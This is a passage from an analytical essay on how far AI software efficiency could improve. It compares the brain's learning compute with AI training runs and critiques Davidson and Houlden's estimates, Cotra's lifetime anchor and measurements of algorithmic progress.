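The AI uses 180,000 times as much data as a human, a gap of 5.3 OOMs. But the brain uses 18 times as much computation on each piece of data, so the compute gap is only 4 OOMs. A training method that needed a hundredth of the data but used a hundred times as much compute on each token would narrow the data gap and leave the compute gap unchanged.

The data gap also depends on what counts as data. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency*, an essay arguing that the brain is close to the best possible learning machine, estimates that GPT-3 trained on about 100 billion words, while a person encounters perhaps 10 billion by the age of 64. But people also learn from what they see. Cannell estimates that we take in an image roughly every 200 milliseconds, and that each compresses to about 100,000 bits. Over a lifetime that comes to 10¹⁵ bits, a thousand times more than the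 10¹² bits in GPT-3's training text.

Board games show how a learner can trade compute for data. By Cannell's estimate, DeepMind's AlphaZero reached the level of human champions at Go after about 40,000 games, roughly as many as a professional plays in ten years. But it examined at least ten times as many imagined positions per move as a person does.

### Running the brain's method on a chip

A FLOP in a brain may be worth more than a FLOP on a chip. Each synapse both stores a value and computes with it, whereas a chip keeps most of its data in separate memory and uses a lot of energy moving it. Cannell estimates that in 2021 a single GPU, the usual kind of AI chip, could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but had less than a thousandth of the memory. A developer would need about 1,000 GPUs to hold the network, and those GPUs could run 1,000 copies of it at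 once, though each copy would use far more energy than a brain. Carlsmith likewise warns that FLOP are only one of the resources a task requires, along with memory and the speed of access to it.

Davidson and Houlden add that evolution shaped the brain's hardware and software together, whereas designers in a software-only intelligence explosion would have to fit their algorithms to existing chips. The brain therefore shows what roughly 10²⁴ FLOP can achieve on purpose-built hardware, and the best software for today's chips might achieve less with the same compute.

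AI software might also need much less compute than Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. Steven Byrnes, in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), points out that Carlsmith estimated the compute needed to imitate neurons, which is a wasteful way to run the algorithm they carry out. A laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds, but it would take vastly longer to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. In Byrnes's biological example, a ring of about 30 neurons produces a rhythm by sending a wave of activity around the ring. Simulating the neurons and their connections takes many operations per step, but a programmer could replace the whole circuit with a sine function. Chips also switch about 10 million times faster than neurons, so they can run step-by-step methods that would be far too slow in a brain.

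Byrnes's argument assumes that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm that people can understand and write down, and that is fundamentally different from today's neural networks. He says he doesn't fully believe this. If the brain's abilities depend on the messy details of 10¹⁴ synapses, there may be no shortcut like the sine function, and imitating the neurons may be close to the best one can do. Vision offers some evidence for shortcuts. By Carlsmith's figures, treating the retina as a detector of edges and motion takes 10⁹ calculations per second, while neural networks that predict its output take 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. But the simpler description leaves out several things the retina does, so only part of that difference is a real saving.

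### Cotra's lifetime anchor

Cotra had used the same 10²⁴ FLOP in her 2020 draft report, known as *Bio Anchors*, to forecast when developers would be able to afford "transformative" AI. The report compared the necessary training compute with several biological quantities, or anchors, including a human lifetime of learning. She assumed that AI training would probably be about 1,000 times less efficient than the brain, which put the middle of her estimate for this anchor at 10²⁷ FLOP.

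Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%, partly because the cost it implied seemed too low. A computation of 10²⁴ FLOP cost about $10 million in 2019, and DeepMind had already used about 10²³ to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II. If transformative AI cost only somewhat more than that, Cotra thought, one of several rich companies would probably have built it. Byrnes replied that companies can't buy an algorithm that nobody has discovered. He also objected to the factor of 1,000, which Cotra based partly on comparisons in which human technologies typically use 1 to 3 OOMs more energy than their natural counterparts and cost 3 to 5 OOMs more to make. Byrnes argued that Carlsmith had already accounted for such inefficiency when converting neurons into FLOP, so Cotra was counting it twice.

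*Bio Anchors* as a whole pointed to the 2050s, which now looks far too late. Alexander traces most of the error to algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that software would become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI's later data put the gain at about 200%. Over six years, those rates compound to factors of 5 and 729. Cotra had relied mainly on the AlexNet study from section 1, which tracked an easy, fixed task, and she assumed that progress on transformative AI would be slower still. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. When John Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's 2023 update of the model, its estimate moved to 2030.

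Faster software progress also allows a check of the lifetime anchor. Cotra stated her requirement in terms of 2020 algorithms. If software improved threefold each year, Grok-3's 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2025 was worth about 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP by 2020 standards, more than 20 times the middle of her estimate. Yet in February 2026, Alexander wrote that nobody had still built artificial general intelligence. So the extra factor of 1,000 was probably too small for the methods that developers actually used. Byrnes could still be right that it was too large for the methods they might one day discover, which determine the ceiling.

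### The case that the brain is already near the ceiling

So far, the efficiency of human lifetime learning has served as a lower bound on what better software could achieve. Cannell argues that it is also close to the upper bound. If so, an AI that learned as efficiently as a person would have little room to improve, and a software-only explosion would end at about that point.

Cannell calculates that the brain's wiring and synapses use at most about ten times the minimum energy that any device of the same size would need for the same signalling. Neurons fire no more than about 1,000 times a second, but he considers this slowness worthwhile because a given amount of energy can support either a small memory with a fast clock or an enormous memory with a slow one, and a learning machine benefits more from memory. Large brains evolved separately in primates, whales and elephants, along with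 lifespans of more than 40 years, as one would expect if a big, slow memory is well suited to a long education.

Cannell also argues that the brain's circuits are close to optimal. People can recognise a complex scene in 100 milliseconds to a second. Each stage of processing takes about 10 milliseconds, so the brain needs only a dozen to a hundred steps in sequence, which he considers close to the minimum. The first layers of artificial networks trained on natural images also tend to develop the same kinds of feature detectors as the visual cortex. He thinks evolution and engineering arrived at the same solution because no other is much better. He extends this conclusion to the whole brain because he considers the cortex a general learning system, whose "visual" areas would learn to process sound if they received it instead of visual input.

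Even if all of this is right, today's AI could become much more efficient before it matched the brain. Cannell accepts that AI still needs far more text than people do to learn language. He estimates that someone who knew how the rest of the brain works could train a brain-sized model on about 1,000 GPUs in a month, for about $1 million. If each GPU does as much arithmetic as a brain, that is 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the standard figure for a human lifetime. Davidson and Houlden's system takes 10²⁸ FLOP. Cannell would expect developers to discover brain-like methods before they needed such a large run, so most of the possible efficiency gains would already have been made when AI reached human level. The leading developers have exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by 2 to 4 OOMs without clearly matching an expert employee, so their methods are evidently not yet that efficient.

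The argument's weakness is that most of it concerns hardware. Neither energy per signal nor Landauer's limit affects how few operations a problem requires. The argument from circuits is more relevant, but a brain that computes in few sequential steps could still waste a great many neurons at each step. Cannell has acknowledged that the case for the brain's software is softer and less quantitative than the case for its hardware.

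Vision is also the most favourable example Cannell could have chosen, because animals have depended on sight for hundreds of millions of years, while people have done mathematics for a few thousand and written software for less than a century. He concedes in a footnote that the brain is probably quite inefficient at newer tasks such as multiplying large numbers. By Carlsmith's estimate, a person who takes 100 seconds to multiply two five-digit numbers on paper uses 10¹⁷ FLOP of brain computation, whereas a chip does it in one operation. Another footnote excludes the methods that people learn and invent, such as those for discovering theories in physics or designing AI algorithms. Those are the skills that matter most in an intelligence explosion. The cortex may well be able to learn any of them, but that doesn't mean it learns or performs them with close to the minimum computation.

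Cannell's conclusion is also conditional. He writes that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine can be, given 10 watts of power, the cooling that a head allows and about 10 billion steps of experience. None of these limits applies to software in a data centre, which can train on thousands of times more experience than a human lifetime allows, and on material selected for the purpose.

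## Estimates of the room for improvement beyond the brain

A learner free of the brain's biological limits should be able to get more out of a given amount of computation than a person does. In their paper for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden list seven ways this could happen, estimate a range for each and add them up. The total makes up more than half of their estimated distance to the ceiling, but it rests on much weaker evidence than their estimate of the gap between AI and the brain.

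### The seven items

| Item | Reason | Gain | In OOMs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little data | A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years | 10 to 100,000 times | 1 to 5 | Calculation from a scaling law |
| Little of it relevant | An AI expert spends at most 8 hours a day learning things that bear on AI research | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 | Rough count of hours |
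| Data quality | Most material is far worse than an outstanding communicator could make it | 3 to 300 times | 0.5 to 2.5 | Guess |
| Physical constraints | A brain's signals are slow and its synapses learn only from nearby activity | 3 to 100 times | 0.5 to 2 | Guess |
| Variation between people | Combining the best human mutations might add more than 100 IQ points | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 | Rough estimate |
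| Better learning rules | Evolution searches blindly and can miss the best design | 3 to 30 times | 0.5 to 1.5 | Guess |
| Coordination | People have to work together through language, which is slow and imperfect | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 | Guess |
| Total | | | 4 to 14 | |

Davidson described the method in the forum discussion of the paper. He interviewed people about how learning could become more efficient than it is in the brain, asked them to guess the size of each gain, and had others review the results. He said readers can see roughly where the numbers come from for the shortage of data, the low relevance of that data and the variation between people. For the other items, he relied on the guesses.

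The count of 10⁹ pieces of data includes every second of a 30-year life, even sleep. Eight hours of study a day is a third of that time, which gives the factor of 3 for relevance. Few people study that much, and some of what they study is irrelevant, such as history or poetry, so the true factor could be well above 10. Someone who works on machine learning for four hours a day over ten years spends about an eighteenth of a 30-year life on it. But in the remaining time they learned to see, talk and reason, which a researcher also needs to do.

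The physical constraints come mostly from how a brain is wired. Its signals travel slowly, so distant regions can't exchange information quickly. A synapse changes in response to nearby activity, whereas gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks, adjusts every weight in the network according to how it contributed to an error. A brain also can't use the same weight in two places. An image classifier can apply one edge detector to a whole picture, but a visual cortex needs a separate detector for each part of the visual field. Software doesn't have these constraints, though it is limited by the chips it runs on.

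Davidson and Houlden suggest that learning rules could be better than the brain's. They give the example of a nerve in the giraffe that runs down the neck and back up again, ending close to where it began. Evolution may have left similar inefficiencies in the brain's learning algorithm. That algorithm also has to fit into the genome, while AI systems could write far more complicated ones.

Copies of an AI could coordinate by passing one another long lists of numbers or by sharing the internal activity of their networks directly, whereas people have to put their thoughts into words.

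### From 14 OOMs to 10

The low ends of the seven ranges multiply to about 7,000, or 4 OOMs, and the high ends to about 9 × 10¹³, or 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden found the high end extreme and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they lowered it to 10 OOMs. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs between their automated AI researcher and a human lifetime of learning gives their total of 6 to 16 OOMs.

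The cap of 10 OOMs is a judgement that depends only loosely on the list. The paper originally gave the sum of the items as 4 to 12 OOMs. After a commenter added them up and got 14, Davidson corrected the sum but left the cap at 10. This increased the allowance for double counting and general implausibility from 2 OOMs to 4, without any new argument about either.

The cap also lowers the middle of the estimate. If each gain is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, measured in OOMs, and the seven are independent, their sum averages 9 OOMs, with a 90% range of about 7 to 11. Sums near 4 or 14 are very unlikely, because all seven gains would have to be at the same end of their ranges. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs for the gap to human learning raises the average to 13 and the 90% range to roughly 10 to 16. Davidson and Houlden's simulation instead treats every value from 6 to 16 as equally likely,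 with an average of 11. The seven ranges therefore imply a higher expected ceiling than the paper uses, unless there is much double counting. The range should also be wider than 10 to 16 if the guesses are all too high or all too low, which is quite possible because they come from one set of interviews.

These totals must be upward gains. Human learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, so a downward gain of 10 OOMs would mean training an expert with 10¹⁴ FLOP, which a brain performs in a tenth of a second. Davidson and Houlden mean that a system trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would be as capable as a human-like learner after 10³⁴. Nobody has observed a human-like learner with even ten times a normal lifetime's computation, so there is no direct evidence of how its abilities would grow.

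### The undertrained brain

The brain's shortage of data is the largest item and the only one supported by a proper calculation. If a synapse counts as a parameter and a second of experience as a token, a 30-year-old brain has had one token for every 100,000 parameters, whereas the Chinchilla scaling law recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. By that standard, the brain is far too large for the amount of data it has received, and a much smaller network trained on more data could have performed as well with much less computation.

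To work out how much less, put N = 10¹⁴ and D = 10⁹ into the original formula:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(10¹⁴)^0.34 + 410.7/(10⁹)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.007 + 1.240 = 2.94

The loss above the floor is 1.247, and 99.4% of it comes from the shortage of data, so more synapses would hardly reduce it. Training compute is about 6ND, which gives 6 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the usual estimate for a human lifetime.

The next step is to find the N and D that reach the same loss with the least compute. Compute is lowest when the ratio of the size term to the data term is 0.28 to 0.34, the inverse of the ratio of their exponents. Splitting 1.247 in that ratio gives 0.563 for the size term and 0.684 for the data term. Solving each term for its unknown gives N = 2.5 × 10⁸ and D = 8.4 × 10⁹.

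| | Brain | Cheapest learner with the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10¹⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁸ |
| Pieces of data | 10⁹ | 8.4 × 10⁹ |
| Training compute | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Loss | 2.94 | 2.94 |

The saving is a factor of about 47,000, or 4.7 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden report 4.5, from code that Tamay Besiroglu wrote for them. The revised constants from section 2 also give 4.7. Their higher floor cancels because both learners have the same loss.

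The assumptions about the brain matter much more than the constants. At 10¹⁵ synapses, the top of the range in section 3, the saving rises to 5.7 OOMs, because the brain would be doing ten times more computation for almost no benefit. Counting a second of experience as one token also raises the estimate. By Cannell's figures for vision, a second carries as much raw information as 50,000 words of text, though most of those bits are surely less useful than words. If the brain learned as much from a second as a language model learns from 1,000 tokens, using the same computation as before, the saving would be 2.3 OOMs. With 50,000 tokens, it would be 1.1 OOMs.

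There is also reason to think that the formula, with these constants, can't describe a brain at all. DeepMind fitted it to language models with between 70 million and about 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The brain in the calculation is thousands of times larger than the largest of those models and has a fifth as much data as the smallest training set. The equivalent learner that needs the least compute to train is an ordinary small language model, a sixth the size of GPT-2 and trained with less than a hundredth of its compute. Taken literally, the calculation implies that in 2019 OpenAI could have matched an adult human with a model smaller than GPT-2.

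The argument holds only if the brain follows a law of the same shape with much better constants. That is possible, but the size of the saving then depends on how much of the brain's remaining error comes from too few synapses and how much from too little experience, which nobody has measured. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the best proportions for a brain might be completely different from Chinchilla's, but they still think it very plausible that the brain is short of data, because no animal lives long enough to learn for thousands of years. Their range for this item starts at a factor of 10, far below the calculated figure, which seems a sensible allowance for the uncertainty.

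### A saving in compute and a gain in capability

The 4.7 OOMs are a downward gain, since they compare two learners with the same loss. Davidson and Houlden add them to a total that they interpret as upward. Converting the downward gain to an upward one requires holding compute at the brain's 6 × 10²³ FLOP and estimating what the best-proportioned learner could do with it.

The formula gives that learner 33 billion parameters, 3 × 10¹² pieces of data and a loss of 1.93. DeepMind's Chinchilla used almost exactly the same amount of compute, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.94. The upward gain is the factor by which a brain-like learner would have to increase its compute to reach 1.93 too. This factor depends on how one enlarges the brain.

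| How the brain-like learner grows | Extra compute to reach a loss of 1.93 | Upward gain in OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Longer life, same number of synapses | 400-fold | 2.6 |
| Longer life and more synapses, in the same proportion | 130,000-fold | 5.1 |
| More synapses, same 30 years | no finite amount | infinite |

In the first case the brain would have to learn for about 12,600 years. In the last case it never reaches the target, because 30 years of data leave 1.24 of avoidable loss however large the brain becomes. The same formula and constants therefore give an upward gain of 2.6 OOMs, 5.1 OOMs or infinity, depending on how the brain grows. The downward figure of 4.7 OOMs would also apply upward only if a brain-like learner needed 47,000 times more compute at every level of ability, which the formula doesn't imply for any of the three ways of growing.

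The first reading is probably the most natural, because the item is about a brain that gets too little data for its size, and the obvious remedy is to give it more data. On that reading, the middle of the published range of 1 to 5 OOMs is about right, but the top is too high.

### The honeybee objection

James Tillman, a research fellow at Forethought, raises a different objection in its podcast episode with Davidson, *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). He doubts the estimate based on Chinchilla scaling because it implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years.

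The calculation roughly supports his claim. A honeybee has about a million neurons and 10⁹ synapses. A million years is 3 × 10¹³ seconds, so at one piece of data per second the bee would use about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of the person's compute. The formula gives the bee a loss of 2.11, against 2.94 for the person. The learner that needs the least compute in the calculation above has a quarter of a bee's synapses and needs only about 270 years.

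Some of the absurdity comes from picturing an actual bee. Developers often train networks with a few hundred million parameters on billions of tokens, and the only strange part is the claim that the result should equal a person. The real objection is that a law about predicting text has been stretched to cover a learner that does many other things.

Biology offers some support for Tillman. If the formula held for brains, increasing the number of synapses from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ while keeping the lifetime at 30 years would lower the loss only from 2.96 to 2.94. Natural selection would hardly have favoured so small an improvement, given that the brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest and large heads make birth dangerous. More likely, the extra synapses help the brain make use of limited experience in a way the formula doesn't capture.

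They may even be the reason that people learn from so few examples. In the formula, extra parameters can make up for missing data only up to a certain point. A brain that uses 100,000 synapses per piece of data may avoid this limit by using a great deal of computation on each example. Shrinking it to the size of a bee's and giving it more data would then remove the feature that makes it learn well. In that case, the saving from better proportions could be small, and much of the largest item in the list would disappear. Removing the whole item would leave a total of 3 to 9 OOMs.

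### How the other ranges were chosen

A commenter questioned the ranges for the other six items, asking Davidson why the one for better learning rules was 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million. Known physical limits barely constrain the answer, and the commenter found nothing else in the paper that does. The commenter likewise saw nothing to rule out a gain of 3,000 or 3 million times from data quality.

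Davidson replied that the commenter had found the weakest item, "better learning rules", which stood for every other possible improvement. A reviewer had pointed out that there might be further fundamental gains, and Davidson thought that leaving them out would bias the estimate downward. He agreed that the paper understated the uncertainty about the ceiling and should have given more probability to very large intelligence explosions. He also thought that a week of research and expert interviews could substantially improve the estimate.

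He argued that the list was some evidence, because the interviews could have turned up no large improvements on the brain but turned up several, which widened his view of what was possible. He conceded that a reader who already believed one of the gains was enormous would find little in the paper to change their mind. After the exchange, Davidson and Houlden added a warning that the gains from the physical constraints and the learning rules could plausibly exceed the paper's upper estimates.

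The commenter was right about the upper ends. For learning rules, the paper's own reasoning implies a possible gain well above a factor of 30. Davidson and Houlden write that, in the limit, AI could hand-code knowledge into a program, as early AI researchers tried to do, instead of having the system learn it. As section 1 explained, a program that already holds a finished model needs no training, so the gain has no upper bound unless one limits what the software may contain at the start. The paper sets no such limit, so only the choice of 30 bounds the gain.

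The range for human variation looks low for a different reason. IQ points aren't a quantity of compute, so converting them requires a judgment about how much more training an average brain would need to match a gain of 100 points. The paper also quotes an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold increase in effective compute might allow 1,000 times more copies, each thinking four times faster and significantly more capable. Davidson and Houlden take this to mean that each copy would exceed the top human expert by about three times the distance between that expert and a median one. A gain of 100 IQ points is a comparable jump, at nearly seven standard deviations. If Greenblatt's estimate is anywhere near correct, a factor of 3 to 10 seems too small for that jump, even allowing for the part of the million-fold increase that goes into extra copies and speed.

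The lower ends of the ranges are easier to defend. A factor of 3 from better teaching material, or from spending all of one's time on relevant subjects, should be believable to anyone who has had both good and bad teachers. The list therefore supports a few OOMs of improvement beyond the brain better than it supports a limit of 10 or 14 OOMs in total.

The commenter who corrected the sum also questioned whether 14 OOMs was as extreme as the paper suggested. The ceiling depends on what arbitrarily advanced technology could do, and people have few reference points for that. The commenter noted that the cost of transistors fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005, but admitted to picking a favourable example.

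Davidson thought the example was great but noted that transistors started far below what evolution had achieved, whereas the list starts from the brain. He suggested energy efficiency as a closer comparison. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, slightly more than today's chips. Davidson and colleagues derived a maximum of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule from Landauer's limit, so engineers could in principle go about 6 OOMs beyond the brain, a little under half of the 14 OOMs.

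Both comparisons are about hardware, and neither limits how well software can learn. But they show that gains of 6 or 8 OOMs have precedents in technology, which weakens the case for cutting the total just because it seems implausible. Davidson tried raising the upper end of the list from 10 to 16 OOMs, which he considered reasonable but higher than he favored. He found that this mainly affected the chance of the most extreme explosions.

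### Whether the gains multiply

Two gains multiply when making one doesn't change the factor gained from the other. In the Chinchilla formula, the gains from better data and from a better balance of parameters and data multiply. If every piece of data is ten times as informative, the best-balanced learner needs a tenth as many pieces to reach the same loss, which cuts its compute by a further factor of ten.

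In practice, there is a trade-off between the quantity and quality of data. At the brain's compute budget, the best-proportioned learner takes in 3 × 10¹² pieces of data, or 97,000 years of experience at one per second. The full quality gain would require all of that data to be as good as what an outstanding communicator produces with significant effort. Davidson and Houlden expect AI systems to assemble such data, including demonstrations of superhuman performance. But producing it also takes compute, which on a fixed budget leaves less for training and experiments.

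Several other items overlap more directly:

- A good curriculum leaves out irrelevant material, so part of the gain in data quality is also a gain in relevance.
- Gradient descent counts as an escape from the brain's physical constraints, but it is also a better learning rule.
- Some people probably learn faster because their brains have slightly better learning algorithms, in which case human variation is a small sample of the same improvements.

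On a strict definition, coordination doesn't belong in the sum. The baseline is the compute that trains one person, and the other six items concern how well a single learner turns training into ability. Coordination makes a large team of already trained systems more productive at runtime by letting them share their thoughts. That may matter as much for AI research as any gain in training, but it is a different quantity, and using it in the growth models requires some rule for converting it.

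Merging the overlapping pairs and dropping coordination would lower the sum by a few OOMs. If relevance counts as part of data quality, and both human variation and better learning rules count as part of the gain from escaping physical constraints, the remaining ranges are 1 to 5, 0.5 to 2.5 and 0.5 to 2, for a total of 2 to 9.5 OOMs. This adjustment is deliberately severe, because the merged items surely don't overlap completely. The upper end is close to Davidson and Houlden's 10, so double counting alone could almost justify their cap. But the same adjustment would halve their lower end to 2, and they left it at 4.

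Davidson and Houlden also run into difficulty when they add the list to the gap between AI and the brain, because AI developers already have several of the advantages on it. Developers choose the proportions of their models with scaling laws, train with gradient descent, share weights across a network and filter their data. If Davidson and Houlden are right that their automated researcher would still be 4 OOMs less efficient than a person, the brain must have other strengths that make up for all of these advantages and another 4 OOMs. If better proportions alone are worth 4.7 OOMs, the rest of the brain's method would have to be almost 9 OOMs better than the AI's.

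To reach the full 6 to 16 OOMs, developers would have to discover those strengths and combine them with everything AI already does well. Some combinations may be impossible. If people learn quickly because they use an enormous number of synapses to process each experience, a system can't learn that way and also have the low compute use of a small network.

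## What past algorithmic progress shows about the room left

If developers have cut the compute a task needs by a factor of 10,000, their software had at least 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of room for improvement when they started. A record of past progress supports no other firm conclusion about the ceiling. Developers have already used those 4 OOMs, and steady progress so far is compatible with either one more OOM or 20 more.

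A slowdown would be more informative, provided it happened on fixed hardware while researchers worked as hard as before. It could mean that they were nearing the ceiling, or that they had exhausted one family of ideas, as happened in matrix multiplication. Between 1990 and 2024, researchers lowered the record exponent only from 2.376 to about 2.371. Ignoring constant factors, that saves about 5% of the operations for the matrices of side 16,384 in section 2. OpenAI's method then cut the operations more than threefold.

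AI compute and research staff have both grown quickly, so nobody has run this test at the frontier. Most of the evidence comes from periods when software and hardware improved together, so it has to be corrected for that.

### How fast software has improved

The standard estimate for language models comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI. They collected more than 200 test results from models published between 2012 and 2023, and fitted a scaling law in which each unit of compute and data counts for more in later years. They estimated that training efficiency doubled every eight to nine months, for a total gain of roughly 22,000-fold, or 4.3 OOMs, over the period. The compute needed to match GPT-2's performance fell faster, by about 2 OOMs in three years, compared with the 1.3 OOMs implied by the general trend.

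Estimates of progress in image recognition depend heavily on the method used. Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study implied that software efficiency doubled every 16 months, while Epoch AI later estimated a doubling time of 9 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Matching AlexNet soon became easy, and few researchers were still trying to do it with as little compute as possible. Epoch AI fitted a scaling law to many models at all levels of accuracy, so its estimate includes improvements that help mainly at higher accuracy.

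Such totals are weak evidence about the room left, as a crude calculation shows. Suppose software efficiency has improved by 4.3 OOMs since 2012, and today's level is equally likely to be anywhere between the 2012 level and the ceiling. Then there is an 80% chance that between 0.5 and 39 OOMs remain. This range also depends on counting from 2012, which is only when the data begin.

Newer estimates of the yearly rate disagree more than the old ones. Epoch AI's 2026 review found published figures for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, ranging from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Some researchers choose a level of capability and plot the smallest training run that reaches it each year. They often fit the trend to only a handful of models, and one such trend came out at 30,000-fold a year. Others fit a statistical model to many systems at once, which usually means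 assuming that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill, a critic of that assumption, calculated that it might have made one estimate up to nine times too high.

The review puts the rate of progress for all of training at about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. That guess includes post-training (the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and reason), which no published estimate fully captures. The 10-fold figure is just below the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's range of 16-fold to 60-fold in section 1.

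One comparison in the review comes close to measuring upward gains, for which Davidson had no data. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, with about the same compute as GPT-3, from 2020. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. From the scores of OpenAI's older models, Epoch AI estimated how much compute the old methods would have needed to match the newer model's score, and found an improvement of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. Over five years that is 1.5 to 3.5 OOMs of extra capability on a fixed budget. The figure may be too high, because developers can train a small model on a large model's output, and the estimate doesn't count the large model's compute.

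### Where the gains came from

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues looked for the inventions behind the efficiency gain of 4.3 OOMs in eleven years. They removed improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10, and their literature survey suggested less than another factor of 10 for everything else, for a combined total of under 2 OOMs.

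They found most of the remainder by comparing designs at several sizes of training run. The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with compute, as section 1 described, while most other improvements gave about the same benefit at every size. According to Epoch AI, extending the curves to 10²³ FLOP yields a total gain of over 20,000-fold, or 2.23-fold a year, mostly from the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the Chinchilla study's advice on dividing compute between a larger model and more data. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and under 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, so the total depends on extending the curves by at least five orders of magnitude.

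Gundlach and colleagues left out improvements in data, which may be larger than the improvements they counted. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired public training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public collections of text from each year. They trained models on the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were nearly independent, so together they multiply efficiency by about 44, or 1.9 per year.

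In 2019 the standard public collection of training text was about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. By 2025 developers could start from the whole web and use a classifier to keep the text that improved a model most. The gains from such filtering are limited because it can only select from a fixed body of text. Patel and Han write that pretraining progress would stall if artificial data added little, though they see no particular reason to expect that.

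They also doubt that the 12-fold figure carries over to large models. Junk text does more harm to a small model because it has little capacity. A large model can tolerate mediocre text, and a developer who filters strictly has to repeat the remaining text dozens of times. The 3.7-fold figure for models may be too low for large ones. Much of the research on model design was meant to keep very large training runs from breaking down, and an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP is too small to show that benefit.

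### Gains that grow with the budget

An improvement whose benefit grows with scale can keep adding to measured algorithmic progress long after its invention. Between the two measurements in section 1, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew roughly as compute to the power 0.42, or 2.6-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. The table extrapolates this trend.

| Compute in the training run | Gain from replacing the LSTM | In OOMs |
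|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 6.3-fold (measured) | 0.8 |
| 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 26-fold (measured) | 1.4 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | about 760-fold (extrapolated) | 2.9 |
| 10²³ FLOP | about 14,000-fold (extrapolated) | 4.1 |

A developer limited to 10¹⁵ FLOP would have gained 0.8 orders of magnitude in efficiency from the transformer, while one who adopted it and then scaled up to 10²³ FLOP would have gained 4.1 without inventing anything else. The second developer's record would look like years of steady software progress, but 3.3 of those orders of magnitude would have come from buying more chips. Those gains aren't available on fixed hardware, so the historical rate overstates how quickly the same ideas would improve efficiency there.

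The ceiling could still be high. A fixed budget of 10²⁷ FLOP is enormous by past standards, and a developer with that budget would immediately get the full benefit of a new scale-dependent algorithm at that size. The developer would miss only the growth in old algorithms' benefits that comes as compute increases.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports a smaller test of the same idea from the University of Chicago. His team took a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters and added three improvements that help at any scale: layer normalization, rotary position embeddings and FlashAttention. Together they raised efficiency about 3.5-fold. Josephson estimates that the transformer alone gave a 10-fold to 50-fold gain for large models, and thinks improvements of that type may account for 99% of the historical total. But the team tested only one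 size of model and relied on the literature to classify many of the algorithms.

His example of progress with little hardware is DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese developer that export controls had cut off from the best chips. Its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on faster chips for the largest Llama 3.1. Several of the methods behind that reduction work best in large models, so a developer limited to small models might have gained little from the same ideas.

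Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale-dependent algorithms inflate the measured rate of algorithmic progress and any estimate of r, the returns to software research. He thinks frequent measurement keeps the distortion small. In his invented example, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and the next with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. It calculates that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, and records a 3.3-fold gain. To measure the gain on fixed hardware, it should run the 2026 algorithms on 10²⁵ FLOP. If the result matches what the 2025 algorithms could do with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true gain is 2.5-fold.

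The error stays small because compute grew only threefold between the two measurements. The next year's comparison uses the 2026 algorithms as the baseline. Their scaling curve already includes whatever they gain from more compute, so the company doesn't count that gain as new software progress. The error grows with a longer wait. If the largest training runs grow 4.5-fold a year, as in section 3, a company that measured the transformer's benefit some time after discovering it would overstate its value on the original budget as follows.

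| Wait before measuring | Growth in compute | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 1 year | 4.5-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 5 years | about 1,800-fold | 23-fold |

Few improvements depend on scale as strongly as the transformer, so the usual error would be smaller. Davidson's reply therefore holds for companies that compare their algorithms every few months. He is guessing that they do, and asks them to publish the figures that would show whether he is right. His reply applies less well to the long historical totals, because the 22,000-fold estimate compares software from 2012 with software from 2023, and compute grew enormously in between.

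### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

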